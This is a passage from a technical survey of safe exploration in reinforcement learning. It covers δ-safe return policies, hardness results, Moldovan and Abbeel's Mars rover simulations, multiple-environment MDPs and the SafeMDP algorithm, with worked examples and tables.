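Safety also depends on how many times the agent takes c. An agent that takes c once and then stops can still get home with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and one that takes it twice with probability 0.648. At a safety level of 0.7, the agent may therefore take c once but not twice. A list of permitted actions cannot express this limit, so Moldovan and Abbeel define safety for whole policies. In a known model at δ = 1, such a list is enough, because an action with any chance of ending in E is unacceptable however rarely the agent takes it.

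Another shortcut is to average the plausible models into one and require safety in the average model. Moldovan and Abbeel reject this with an example that has three states and two equally likely models. Repeating one action forever is safe in the average model but unsafe under the belief. The shortcut confuses static and resampled models, as described earlier.

Using the average model can give a probability of one for getting home when the true probability is zero. Suppose the way home leads through two gates, and the agent considers two models equally likely. In one model, the first gate opens and the second is jammed. In the other, the reverse is true, so the agent cannot get home in either. In the average model, each gate opens on half of all attempts, so an agent that keeps pushing gets home with probability one.

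### Bad news

A δ-safe plan is safe on average over everything the agent may later learn, so the agent may still learn that it cannot return. Suppose an agent steps over a ledge, believing with probability 0.8 that a ramp leads back up. From below, it can see whether the ramp is there. Its chance of returning then rises to one with probability 0.8 and falls to zero with probability 0.2. The step was 0.8-safe, even though the agent is stuck if there is no ramp.

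As long as the agent keeps to one outbound plan and one return policy, each new observation leaves its probability of failure unchanged on average. The probability is therefore a martingale, and if it starts at 1 − δ, Ville's inequality implies that the chance of it ever reaching c is at most (1 − δ)/c. At δ = 0.98, for example, the agent has at most a 4 percent chance of ever seeing its risk of failure reach one half. This bound assumes that the true model is drawn from the agent's belief, so it need not hold if that belief was wrong from the start.

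A stricter rule imposes the safety level at every later belief in the plan as well as at the start. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) considers such a rule, arguing that a probability constraint imposed only at the start ignores how the agent's future beliefs are distributed. Under this rule, the step over the ledge fails at every safety level above zero, because one of the two possible observations leaves the agent with no chance of return. More generally, if the observations will settle which model is true, the rule requires a return probability of δ in every model with non-zero weight, so a high probability in one model no longer makes up for a low one in another.

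When no plan meets the required level any more, the agent in Moldovan and Abbeel's 2011 workshop version drops the exploration objective and maximises its probability of return.

### How hard it is to check

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the exact constraint is NP-hard, by a reduction from 3SAT. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether k variables can each be set to true or false so that all n clauses in a list are satisfied. Each clause contains three literals, each a variable or its negation, and is satisfied if at least one literal is true.

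The reduction turns the formula into a problem in which an agent starts at a state S and must pass through n stages to reach the home state D. Each stage represents one clause and has three states, one for each literal, and the agent must pass through one of them. It can leave that state only if the literal is true; otherwise it gets stuck. The agent does not know the truth values and believes that all 2ᵏ assignments are equally likely.

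Suppose the outbound policy steps from D to S and waits there, so that the agent is always at S when recalled after the first step. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, the return policy can pick, in each stage, a stop whose literal is true under that assignment. The agent then gets home with probability at least 2⁻ᵏ. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, every model contains a stage with three traps, and the probability of return is zero. A fast method for deciding whether this probability is above zero would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

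Correlation between stops makes the problem hard. The same variable may appear at a stop in the first stage and, negated, at a stop in the seventh, so no route through both stops can succeed. If every stop had its own independent coin, every route would succeed with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the problem would be trivial. The compact description of the belief also adds to the difficulty. Given an explicit list of the models, a computer could check one by one whether home is reachable in any of them, but k coins stand for 2ᵏ models.

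The theorem concerns whether any δ-safe policy exists. In this construction, one always does, because an agent that never leaves D is safe at every level. Strictly, the construction shows only that it is hard to check whether a given outbound policy is δ-safe.

The safety levels are also tiny. With 20 variables and a single satisfying assignment, the hard question is whether the agent gets home with probability zero or about one in a million, whereas an engineer might ask for δ = 0.98. Adding a model in which every stop is open, and giving it most of the weight, can raise the hard threshold to any level, but the answer still depends on a difference of one in a million or less.

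A later result shows hardness at levels that matter in practice. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) considers the problem of finding one policy with the best average result over an explicit list of equally weighted models. It builds six models for each clause of a 3SAT formula, one for each order of the three literals. The agent starts at the first variable and chooses true or false. If the choice makes the literal true, the agent moves to a state called "done". Otherwise it moves to the next variable, with three tries in total.

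If the formula is satisfiable, one policy reaches "done" in every model, but finding a policy whose average success is above 7/8 by any fixed margin is still NP-hard. If "done" is home, the hard cases include distinguishing certain return from a return probability of about 0.88.

The policies in this theorem may depend on the current state and the step number but not on earlier states. An agent that remembered earlier states could sometimes work out which clause it is in, but memory does not remove the difficulty in general. Grand-Clément notes that, for discounted rewards, maximising the average over just two equally weighted models is NP-hard, even for policies that use the whole history.

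### A bound that a computer can handle

Moldovan and Abbeel approximate the problem by replacing the return probability with a lower bound that is easy to compute, and they require this bound to be at least δ. Every policy that meets the requirement is δ-safe, but the requirement also rules out some δ-safe policies.

The idea comes from Moldovan and Abbeel's workshop version, where they observe that planning with a safety constraint takes only one linear program when the agent knows the transition probabilities. They therefore treat the average model as the true one and adjust the rewards to make up for the error. The bound avoids a circular dependence between the exact adjustment and the policy, each of which depends on the other. Recalculating them repeatedly could keep switching between bad policies forever.

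To derive it, fix a policy that takes action a in state s. Let P(s′) be the probability of landing in s′, which varies from model to model, and let p(s′) be its average under the belief. Let V_P(s′) be the probability of getting home from s′ when P is true, and let W be the average of V_P over the belief. Away from home,

W(s) = E[ Σ P(s′) V_P(s′) ] = Σ p(s′) W(s′) + Σ E[ (P(s′) − p(s′)) V_P(s′) ].

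The first sum is ordinary planning in the average model. The second is the exact correction, a sum of covariances. The correction is negative when the models in which the agent is likely to land in s′ are also those in which s′ is a bad place to be. This happens whenever one hidden fact, such as a jammed gate, both holds the agent back now and will hold it back later.

Because V_P depends on the whole policy, the exact correction is as hard to handle as the original problem. But V_P is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1, and each term of the second sum is at least E[min(0, P(s′) − p(s′))]. Adding these up gives a correction that does not depend on the policy:

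σ(s, a) = Σ E[ min(0, P(s′) − p(s′)) ].

Moldovan and Abbeel's Theorem 2 states that the true average W is at least the value in the average model when the agent pays σ each time it acts. (In the version in the conference proceedings, the theorem has "max" in place of "min". This is a misprint, since σ must be negative or zero.)

The size of σ is half the expected L1 distance between the true next-state distribution and the average one. A worst-case planner with an L1 set assumes that probability equal to half the set's radius shifts to the worst outcome. The bound is similar but uses the average distance instead of the largest. It penalizes only uncertainty about the transition probabilities, so if the agent knows that a shortcut succeeds with probability 0.8, then P equals p and σ is zero.

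The bound must cover both the way out and the way back. Moldovan and Abbeel apply the theorem to each, which leaves two planning problems.

The way back is an ordinary planning problem in the average model. The agent finds the return policy with the highest value v, where v is 1 at home and elsewhere

v(s) = max over a of [ σ(s, a) + Σ p(s′) v(s′) ].

The way out is a constrained planning problem. The agent maximises its expected reward for exploring, subject to

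E[ Σ γᵗ ( (1 − γ) v(S_t) + γ σ(S_t, A_t) ) ] ≥ δ,

where the sum runs over all steps t, and the expectation follows the outbound policy in the average model. The factor γᵗ(1 − γ) is the probability that the recall comes at step t. Linear programming solves both problems efficiently.

If return is certain in the average model, the constraint requires the expected total of the charges, out and back, to be at most 1 − δ. When δ is 0.98, the expected charges for uncertain moves can total at most 0.02, so the agent must otherwise keep to moves whose outcomes it knows.

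The solution to the constrained problem is usually a randomised policy, and Moldovan and Abbeel found that following it sometimes led to inefficient random walks. Their agent instead takes the action with the highest safety value among those the policy might choose. It then updates its belief with what it sees and solves both problems again.

### One uncertain move home

Suppose the agent is one move from home. It assigns probability 0.8 to the move always succeeding and 0.2 to the move always leaving it where it is. The true probability of return is 0.8, because if the first attempt fails, every later attempt will fail too.

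In the average model, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 independently of the others, so the agent gets home with probability 1.0. A planner that uses the average model would accept this situation at any safety level.

For the bound, the charge has two parts. The probability of reaching home is 0 with belief 0.2, which is 0.8 below its average, and this contributes −0.16. The probability of staying put is 0 with belief 0.8, which is 0.2 below its average, and this contributes another −0.16. So σ = −0.32. The value of the return policy satisfies

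v = −0.32 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × v,

and the solution is v = 0.6. The bound puts the risk of failure at 0.4, twice its true size. Half of the charge is unnecessary here. The exact correction is −0.16, and with that in place of σ the equation gives 0.8, the right answer.

In general, if the belief gives the move probability q, the true return probability is q and the bound is 2q − 1. The bound is negative, and therefore useless, when q is below 0.5. The penalties for several such moves in a row add up.

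| Uncertain moves on the way home | Belief in each move | True return, separate causes | True return, one shared cause | Average model | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.80 |

If one hidden fact, such as the firmness of the sand, decides whether all the moves work, the true probability of return is much higher than if a separate fact decides each move. The bound is the same in both cases because σ is computed separately for each state and action. The agent still benefits from the correlation once it starts to learn. After one success on firm sand, its belief that each of the other moves will work rises to one, and the charges disappear the next time it plans.

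### Grid worlds and a piece of Mars

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method in simulation. In the grid worlds described earlier, the agent initially considers all five heights equally likely for each unseen square. Its reward for a move is proportional to the number of unknown squares the move would reveal. This is a variant of R-max, an exploration algorithm that treats every insufficiently known action as though it gave the highest possible reward.

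One of these worlds reproduces the calculation above. Moving east is safe with probability 0.8, because only one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the way back. An agent with δ = 1 does not go east, although there is much more to discover there. An agent with δ = 0.6 or less does go east. For δ between 0.6 and 0.8, the move is δ-safe, but the bound rules it out.

In randomly generated grids of 100 to 1,600 squares, the safe agent typically uncovered more of the map than three explorers without a safety constraint. An explorer that ignores the way back soon gets stuck at the bottom of a cliff it cannot climb. A safety constraint would not speed up exploration in a world where the agent can undo every move.

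The larger test used real terrain, a 2 by 1 kilometre area of Mars, with heights from the HiRISE camera on a NASA orbiter. Moldovan and Abbeel divided it into a 50 by 100 grid of 20-metre squares and modelled the rover on NASA's Mars Science Laboratory. The simulated rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but up slopes of no more than 5 degrees. It started with a blurred version of the orbital data and took more accurate measurements as it drove, with errors that grew with distance. Each run lasted 15,000 steps.

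The measure of success was the reduction in entropy, or how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain fell from start to end.

| Safety constraint | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 ± 1.47 |
| Level 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 ± 7.14 |
| Level 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 ± 3.19 |
| None (level 0) | 3,214 | 1.62 ± 0.26 |
| Level 0.98 in the average model | as poor as with no constraint | 2.55 ± 0.42 |

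Without a constraint (level 0), the rover soon got stuck in a crater. It learned more than twice as much at level 0.98, and about eleven times as much at level 0.70. Lowering the level gives the rover more freedom, which begins to hurt somewhere between 0.70 and 0, but the runs don't show where. At level 1 the rover could not explore, because the belief gave every unmeasured slope some chance of being too steep.

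The constraint in the average model failed even though its nominal level was 0.98. In that model, a slope that is too steep today may be passable tomorrow.

These runs are limited evidence. Moldovan and Abbeel give one entropy figure for each level on one piece of terrain, and they do not report how often a rover became unable to return, which is what δ is meant to control. The moves are also deterministic, so each one always works or never does. The run at level 0.98 took nearly six seconds a step, which comes to about a day of computing for a map of 5,000 squares.

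### From one step to a lifetime

The definition of δ-safety uses a fixed home state, but in the printed algorithm home moves with the agent. Each pass through the loop starts by setting s₀ to the agent's current state, and the return policy must lead back to that s₀. At every step, the agent therefore checks that it will be able to return to where it is now, rather than to where it started.

Later papers describe the guarantee differently. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) credits the method with always keeping a policy that returns to the start state. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) describes a probabilistic guarantee at every time step, which is closer to the printed loop. The workshop version also fits the reading in which the home state moves, because Moldovan and Abbeel call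 a move from s to s′ safe there if some policy is guaranteed to lead from s′ back to s.

At δ = 1 the difference does not matter, because an agent that can undo each move with certainty can retrace its whole path to the original start. This applies to the workshop experiments, which required certainty, but not to the Mars runs.

When δ is below 1, the risks accumulate from move to move. Because a recall is unlikely to come before the next step, the constraint in effect requires that the agent can undo that step with probability about δ. If the agent makes 35 moves that each carry the full 2% risk allowed at δ = 0.98, and the risks are independent, the probability that it can retrace them all is 0.98³⁵, or about 0.49. If the risks are not independent, they may add up, as with confidence sets rebuilt many times, and after 50 such moves no guarantee is left. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial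 Observability* (2026) proves a guarantee of the same multiplicative form for a different controller, with a fixed failure probability in each of M intervals.

This is a limit on the method's guarantee, not a forecast. Most moves in the grid worlds and on Mars cross terrain the agent has already seen and use little or none of the allowance.

Fixing home at the original start would not be enough to solve the problem, because replanning renews the allowance. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) shows this with a car that should drive through two curves as fast as possible while keeping its total crash probability to at most 0.1. The first plan uses the whole 0.1 on the first curve and takes the second slowly, at speed 70. If the car gets through the first curve, it replans with a fresh limit of 0.1 and raises its speed for the second curve to 90. If it uses the full limit both times, its total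 risk is 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, which exceeds 0.1 even though each plan met its constraint.

A moving home also affects an agent that has already failed. When the rover falls into a crater, the next pass makes the crater floor its home. A rover that stays there is at home with probability one, so it satisfies the constraint and continues exploring inside the crater. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) criticises a similar weakness in some measures of learning performance, which compare the agent with the best it could do from its present state. Under these measures, an agent in a state the paper calls Hell, where every action earns the same low reward for ever, counts as a success.

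An operator who cares about the whole mission has to set a requirement that covers all of it. One way is to put a single constraint on the entire trajectory, as *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) does for the probability of staying in a safe set over a fixed number of steps. Another is to divide the permitted risk among the steps in advance. If the rover divided it equally, keeping the total below 2 percent over 15,000 steps would limit the risk at each step to 1 in 750,000. An unequal division that reserves the risk for the few moves that need it would work better.

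Plaut and colleagues obtain a guarantee for a whole run in a different way. They first show why some assumption is needed. If one of two untried actions leads to lasting high reward and the other to lasting low reward, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand, no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Moldovan and Abbeel assume a belief about the dynamics, and their guarantee is only as good as that belief. Plaut and colleagues instead let the agent ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations and assume that what it learns carries over to similar states. Under further standard assumptions, the agent's average shortfall per step relative to the mentor goes to zero over time, and so does the rate at which it asks for help. The agent and the mentor are each judged on the states they reach, so the shortfall includes reward the agent loses by falling into a trap, even if it then acts as well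 as the trap allows.

### What took its place

The 2012 experiments are now of historical interest, and later researchers replaced most of the methods behind them. Turchetta and colleagues objected that solving a large linear program at every step takes a lot of computation even for small state spaces. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes the agent knows where each action leads and is uncertain only about which states are safe to enter. A graph search can then check whether the agent can return, and the guarantee covers the whole exploration with high probability. They kept the central idea that the agent may enter a state only if it can get out again.

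*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* points out that methods of this family treat transitions as deterministic, and it describes the 2012 work as the only known earlier method for transitions that are both random and unknown. It adds that Moldovan and Abbeel also assumed a good deal, since their agent knows in advance how the visible features of a place, such as its height, determine the effects of actions there.

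By the 2020s, much of the work on returning safely had moved to continuous systems. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes several methods that plan a short way ahead and ensure that the agent can always return to a safe state or switch to a backup policy. Some of these newer methods don't average over a belief. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) requires an exploratory plan to end in a safe set under every model that the agent still considers possible, so a model with a weight of one percent can rule out a plan that a 0.98-safe agent would have carried out.

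## 2014 to 2026: one return policy for a finite list of models

A policy that is 0.98-safe under a belief may fail completely in any model whose weight is 0.02 or less. Researchers in formal verification have studied the stricter requirement that one policy work in every model on a finite list. Raskin and Sankur (2018) named this setting in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, which first appeared in 2014. A multiple-environment Markov decision process consists of several transition models over the same states and actions. One of them is true throughout, and the agent sees its current state but not which model is true.

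Raskin and Sankur give the example of a doctor who needs a treatment plan for a patient from one of two populations that respond differently, when no diagnosis can tell which one. The plan can adapt to how the patient responds, but it must work for both populations. Van der Vegt and colleagues add that such lists of models also arise when several experts describe the same system differently, or when an obstacle's location is unknown and each possible location gives one model. Raskin (2026), in *An Introduction to Multi-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, surveys the results since 2014, and Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, extend the setting to agents that also see only part of the state.

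Raskin and Sankur ask, among other things, whether a single policy reaches a set of target states with probability one in every model, and van der Vegt and colleagues concentrate on this question. If home is the target, this is exactly uniform return, so their theorems about it apply unchanged, even though none of these papers is about reversibility.

A finite list of models preserves the dependence between transition probabilities in different states, which rectangular sets remove. It therefore avoids the excessive pessimism that Raskin and Sankur criticise in Nilim and El Ghaoui's approach.

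### A state and a remaining list

The agent rules out every model in which a transition it has observed is impossible, and it never has to add a model back to the list. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, van der Vegt and Junges, 2024) calls this monotonic information gain. This property depends on the true model staying fixed. An agent tracking a moving object, by contrast, can know where the object is at noon and have lost it by one o'clock.

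Whether the agent can return home therefore depends on both its state and the remaining list of models. At the fork with the trap, B allows uniform return only once one of the two models has been struck out. Van der Vegt and colleagues prove that if any policy returns with probability one in every model, so does one that chooses its action from the current state and list alone, though it may have to randomise. Striking out models never makes return harder, so a program has to store only the largest returnable lists for each state.

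Their example has two states, three models and two questions. The answer to each question is either "switch", which moves the agent to the other state, or "stay", which leaves it where it is.

| True model | Answer to question 1 | Answer to question 2 | Guess that leads home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | switch | switch | 1 |
| 2 | stay | switch | 2 |
| 3 | stay | stay | 3 |

The solution starts from the shortest lists. With one model left, the agent guesses it and gets home. With models 2 and 3 left, any guess fails in one of them, but question 2 leaves a single model whatever the answer. With models 1 and 2 left, question 1 does the same. With all three left, question 1 leaves either model 1 alone or models 2 and 3. Both lists are returnable, so the full list is too, with at most two questions and a guess.

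Now suppose the agent cannot ask question 2. It can still be sure of getting home from the same state if its list is {1, 2} or {1, 3}, but not if the list is {2, 3}, because it has no way to tell those two models apart. With the full list, it therefore can't guarantee a return probability above one half, which it achieves by asking question 1 and tossing a coin if the answer is "stay".

### Two models: taking turns

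Raskin and Sankur decide uniform return in polynomial time when there are only two models. A transition that only one model allows reveals the true model, and the agent then faces an ordinary problem with a known model. The algorithm replaces each such transition with a step to home if the revealed model allows almost-sure return from the landing state, and with a step into a trap otherwise.

Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, delete every state from which one of the models has no almost-sure return, and every action that might lead to a deleted state in any model, until nothing changes. In the remaining region W, each model m has a policy π_m that returns with probability one from every state of W, and none of these policies can leave W before reaching home, whichever model is true. This strengthens per-model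 return, because trying the wrong policy never rules out returning home later.

Claim: every state in W has uniform return.

To prove this, let the agent follow the policies in turn, each for |W| steps, until it is home, where |W| is the number of states in W. Suppose m is the true model. Whenever the turn of π_m comes, the agent is still in W, and π_m has a path home of at most |W| steps. The agent follows that path with probability at least p_min^|W|, where p_min is the smallest non-zero transition probability. The probability that the agent is not home after n rounds is therefore at most (1 − p_min^|W|)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. The agent can also choose a policy at random at every step.

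For example, an agent may face two sticky doors. In one model, the left door opens on half of all pushes and the right door never opens. In the other, the doors are swapped. A failed push is possible in both models, so it rules out neither. Yet an agent that pushes the doors alternately gets out with probability one, and it learns which model is true only when it leaves. At the fork with the trap, the algorithm deletes both roads, because each may end in the trap, and then deletes B itself.

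### Longer lists

With more than two models, an observation may shorten the list and still leave several. The algorithm then calls itself on the shorter list to find out which landing states are returnable, marks them as home or trap, and solves the problem for the current list as before. Each nested call has at least one model fewer, so k models give at most k levels. Van der Vegt and colleagues show that each level needs only polynomial memory, which puts the problem in PSPACE. The algorithm can still take a long time, because k models have 2ᵏ possible lists, which is more than a trillion for forty models. For any fixed k, the time is polynomial in the number of states and actions.

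To show that no easier class will do, van der Vegt and colleagues turn a type of logical puzzle into a return problem. In the puzzle, a player sets some variables to true or false and coin tosses set the others, in a fixed order. The player must make every clause in a list true however the coins fall. (Logicians call this a quantified Boolean formula, and solving such formulas is the standard PSPACE-complete problem.)

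The return problem has one model for each clause. The agent goes through the variables in order, choosing the values of some and seeing how coins set the others. In each clause's model, the agent returns home as soon as a variable takes a value that makes the clause true, and falls into a trap if none does. A policy therefore returns with certainty in every model exactly when it solves the puzzle. For example, suppose a coin sets x, the agent then sets y, and the clauses are "x or y" and "not x or not y". The agent gets home in both models if it always sets y to the opposite of x.

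A return policy may also need a lot of memory. Van der Vegt and colleagues construct a building with n rooms in a row and 2n models. The agent always leaves room i by the left exit in model 2i − 1 and by the right exit in model 2i. In every other model, the two exits are equally likely. The exit taken from each room therefore rules out exactly one model, and n remain at the end. The agent then has n guesses at the true model. A correct guess leads home, and n wrong guesses lead to a trap. The agent must remember exactly which n models are left, and there are 2ⁿ possibilities, so with 40 models every successful policy needs more than a million memory states.

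This result is less of a problem than it may seem for an agent that can take notes, because 20 bits are enough to distinguish a million memory states. Working out what to do for each list is generally harder. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that S × k × 2ᵏ memory states are always enough, where S is the number of states, and that the policy then needs no randomisation.

The difficulty depends on the return probability the agent must achieve. The table's last column covers an agent that knows the model but sees only part of the state. EXPTIME-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve in exponential time, and no algorithm can correctly answer every case of an undecidable problem.

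| Required probability of return | Fixed number of models (two or more) | List of any length | One model, partly hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above zero in every model | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| One in every model | polynomial | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| As close to one as desired in every model | polynomial | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| A given level, up to a small error | NP-hard | NP-hard | undecidable |

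A positive probability of return is easy to achieve because the agent can pick one of the per-model return policies at random and has some chance of picking the right one. For safety levels below one (the last row), Raskin and Sankur show that the problem is already NP-hard with two models, even when the agent can never come back to a state it has left.

### The 2023 benchmarks

Van der Vegt and colleagues also wrote a program, PAGE, that looks for a return policy or shows that none exists. It explores state-list pairs step by step instead of building all of them. They compared it with two existing methods for partly hidden states. One builds up the beliefs the agent can reach, and the other uses a logic solver to search for larger and larger policies. Each run had 30 minutes and 32 gigabytes of memory. The table gives times in seconds on problems where a policy exists, and a dash means the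 program ran out of time or memory.

| Problem | Models | States | PAGE, longest lists first | PAGE, shortest lists first | Belief method | Logic solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden hole | 39 | 152 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 12.6 | 121.3 |
| Hidden hole | 199 | 474 | – | 6.4 | – | – |
| Crossing a road | 99 | 4,000 | 6.1 | 5.9 | – | – |
| Catching a ghost | 256 | 14,641 | 65.3 | 82.5 | 16.2 | – |
| Building with n rooms | 16 | 35 | 7.5 | 2.4 | 4.1 | – |
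| Building with n rooms | 20 | 43 | 197.6 | 131.4 | 217.6 | – |
| Building with n rooms | 24 | 51 | – | – | – | – |

The hidden-hole problem is the closest to a problem of return. The agent crosses a grid that has a hole somewhere in it. It cannot climb out of the hole, but it senses danger when it is one square away. PAGE solved this problem with 199 possible holes, but only when it explored short lists first, which was not the default. On the ghost problem, the older belief method was four times as fast as PAGE.

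Run time depends less on the number of states than on how many different lists of models the agent can end up with. PAGE handled thousands of states in the road problem, where a single car has an unknown starting position, but failed on a building with 51 states. All the test problems are puzzles with handwritten lists, so they give little evidence of how well the method would work on models that an agent has estimated from data.

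PAGE can also miss a return policy if the agent can come back to a state without having excluded any model. To save work, PAGE lets an imagined opponent choose again from the remaining models at every step, after the agent has chosen its action. A policy that beats this opponent returns in every model. But at the sticky doors the opponent can always choose the model in which the agent is pushing the wrong door, so no policy beats it, although alternating between the doors works in both real models.

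### The missing card and the duplicate card

Chatterjee and colleagues use two card games to distinguish almost-sure from limit-sure success. In one game, someone has removed a card from a deck of 52, and the agent must name it. The agent may look at the top card as often as it likes, and the cards are shuffled after each look. There are 52 models, one for each card that may be missing, and each new card the agent sees rules one out. With probability one it sees all 51 remaining cards, after about 230 looks on average. It can then name the missing card without any risk of error, so return is almost sure if winning counts as getting home.

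In the other game, someone has added a second copy of one card, and the agent must name the duplicate. Any card can turn up in any model, so no look rules out a model. The duplicate turns up twice as often as each other card, so the agent can name the card it has seen most. By a normal approximation, its chance of being wrong is at most one percent after about 2,000 looks. More looks can bring this chance arbitrarily close to zero but never to zero, so return is limit-sure but not almost sure.

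As with a single model, almost-sure return over a list depends only on supports. The agent needs only a policy with finite memory, and such a policy gets it home with probability one if and only if some path home remains from every situation the agent can reach. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that two models with the same supports count as one, so a list of a thousand models that differ only in how often a climb succeeds can be treated as a single model for this purpose.

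For limit-sure return the probabilities can matter, because the agent may tell models apart by sampling. Suppose a transition has probability d₁ in one model and d₂ in another. Raskin and Sankur show by Hoeffding's inequality that

K = 2 ln(1/ε) / (d₂ − d₁)²

samples are enough to identify the model with an error probability of at most ε. With ε = 0.01, 19 samples distinguish a success rate of 0.9 from one of 0.2, but distinguishing 0.50 from 0.51 takes about 92,000. The agent must be able to take these samples without leaving the region where it can keep sampling, in either model. A rover that risks falling into a pit on every test climb cannot do so.

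Sometimes waiting is enough, as in a case from Chatterjee and colleagues, retold here with a hiker who wants to get down from a mountain. In one model, a cable car arrives in any given minute with probability 0.1, but its builders destroyed the old path, so anyone who takes the path gets stuck. In the other model, there is no cable car and the path is intact. If the hiker waits 44 minutes for a cable car and then takes the path, the probability of getting down is about 0.99 in the first model and one in the second. A longer wait brings the first probability closer to one but never all the way, because a wait of any length can pass without a cable car in both models. Here the exact probabilities do not matter, but return is still only limit-sure. With many models, the difficulty is finding an order in which the agent can safely give them up.

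### Belief and worst case

An agent with a belief over the list can maximise its average probability of return instead of the lowest one. If every model has a positive prior weight, the two criteria agree on whether the agent can return with probability one, and on whether it can return with probability arbitrarily close to one. The proof by Bordais and Raskin also shows that if every model has weight at least d and a policy's average return probability is at least 1 − dε, then its return probability is at least 1 − ε in every model. A single model below 1 − ε would bring the average below 1 − dε. With a smallest weight of 0.01, an average of 0.9999 guarantees at least 0.99 in every model.

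When the probability of success is below one, the criteria can recommend different policies. In the deck with two copies of one card and one of the other, suppose the agent gets a single draw before it must say which card is doubled. If it names the card it drew, it is right with probability 2/3 in both models, and no policy guarantees more. If it starts with a weight of 3/4 on card 2 being doubled, it still gives card 2 a probability of 3/5 after drawing card 1, so it must name card 2 whatever it draws to maximise its average. That raises its average probability of being right from 2/3 to 3/4, but the probability falls to zero if card 1 is the doubled one.

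Bordais and Raskin also prove that the best return probability the agent can guarantee in every model equals the minimum, over all priors, of the best average return probability it can achieve under that prior. The guarantee cannot exceed the best average under any prior, since an average is never below its smallest term. The converse follows from a generalised form of von Neumann's minimax theorem for two-player games, which applies because the list of models is finite. The theorem lets the agent choose a whole policy at random before it sets out, so Bordais and Raskin show that a single policy that randomises along the way does as well as this random choice in every model.

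A fork with two risky roads illustrates this. An agent that does not get home falls into a trap.

| Road | Return probability in model 1 | Return probability in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Right | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If the agent gives model 1 the weight w, the average return probability is 0.2 + 0.8w on the left road and 0.6 − 0.2w on the right. The agent should go left at w = 0.9, for an average of 0.92, and right at w = 0, for an average of 0.6. The least favourable prior is w = 0.4, where both roads give 0.52.

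The left road guarantees a probability of 0.2 of getting home, and the right road guarantees 0.4. But if the agent goes left with probability 0.2 and right with probability 0.8, it gets home with probability 0.52 in either model. Randomisation helps here because the two roads have their worst cases in different models. Under a fixed belief it never helps, because the average for a mixture lies between the averages for the two roads. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, randomisation is also unnecessary for almost-sure and limit-sure return.

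An agent with good grounds for w = 0.9 would lower its own estimate of its chance of getting home from 0.92 to 0.52 if it tossed the weighted coin to get the guarantee. Tossing the coin makes sense if the agent has no basis for a prior, or if someone else will hold it to account for each model separately. Otherwise it is hard to justify, since the true model does not depend on what the agent believes or does.

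Certain and merely probable return also differ in how much memory the best policy needs. Raskin and Sankur give an example in which the agent samples an informative transition until chance ends the sampling, and must then guess the model. The best policy keeps an exact count, however long the sampling lasts. Every policy with finite memory does slightly worse, but such policies can come arbitrarily close to the best result.

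Bordais and Raskin compute the best average under a given prior with an algorithm that follows the belief until some model's weight is negligible, drops that model, and continues with the shorter list. At least one weight very probably falls close to zero if the agent makes enough transitions whose probabilities differ between the models, and dropping a model of weight w changes the best average by at most w. The algorithm needs exponential memory in general, and polynomial memory if the length of the input grows in proportion to the denominators of the probabilities.

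The same algorithm also handles the worst case. It computes the best average for each prior on a fine grid and takes the lowest of these values. The earlier method of Chatterjee and colleagues needed doubly exponential memory. With two models, a search much like bisection replaces the grid. At the fork with the risky roads, this search would converge on a weight of 0.4.

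## 2016 to 2019: growing a set of states with a certified way back

A finite list of models is of little use to a rover on unmapped ground, because nobody could list every shape the terrain might have. The rover can instead assume that the ground changes gradually, so a measurement in one place limits what the ground can be like a metre away. Two methods, from 2016 and 2019, use assumptions of this kind to grow a certified set of states from a small home. In both, every action has a single outcome, so the only uncertainty is which model is true.

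### Known moves, unknown dangers

In SafeMDP, a 2016 algorithm by Turchetta and colleagues, the agent knows where each move leads but not which states are safe to enter. Every state s has a safety value g(s), and the agent must never enter a state whose value is below a threshold h. It can measure g(s) only by visiting s, and the measurements are noisy.

This is uncertainty about the transition model in another form. If entering an unsafe state ruins the agent, every unsafe state is a trap, and each plausible g gives a model with its own traps. A route home that is safe under every plausible g is a single return policy that works in all these models, so it gives uniform return.

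The agent describes its uncertainty about g with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The process gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every state, visited or not, and a measurement at one state also reduces the uncertainty at nearby states. After t measurements, the agent forms an interval for each state that extends √βₜ standard deviations on either side of the estimate, then intersects it with all earlier intervals for that state. As a result, the lower end l(s) never falls and the upper end u(s) never rises, so the certified set never shrinks.

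The agent also assumes that g is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance. If d(s, s′) is the distance between two states, then g(s) is at least l(s′) − L·d(s, s′), even if the agent has never visited s.

### How a state joins the certified set

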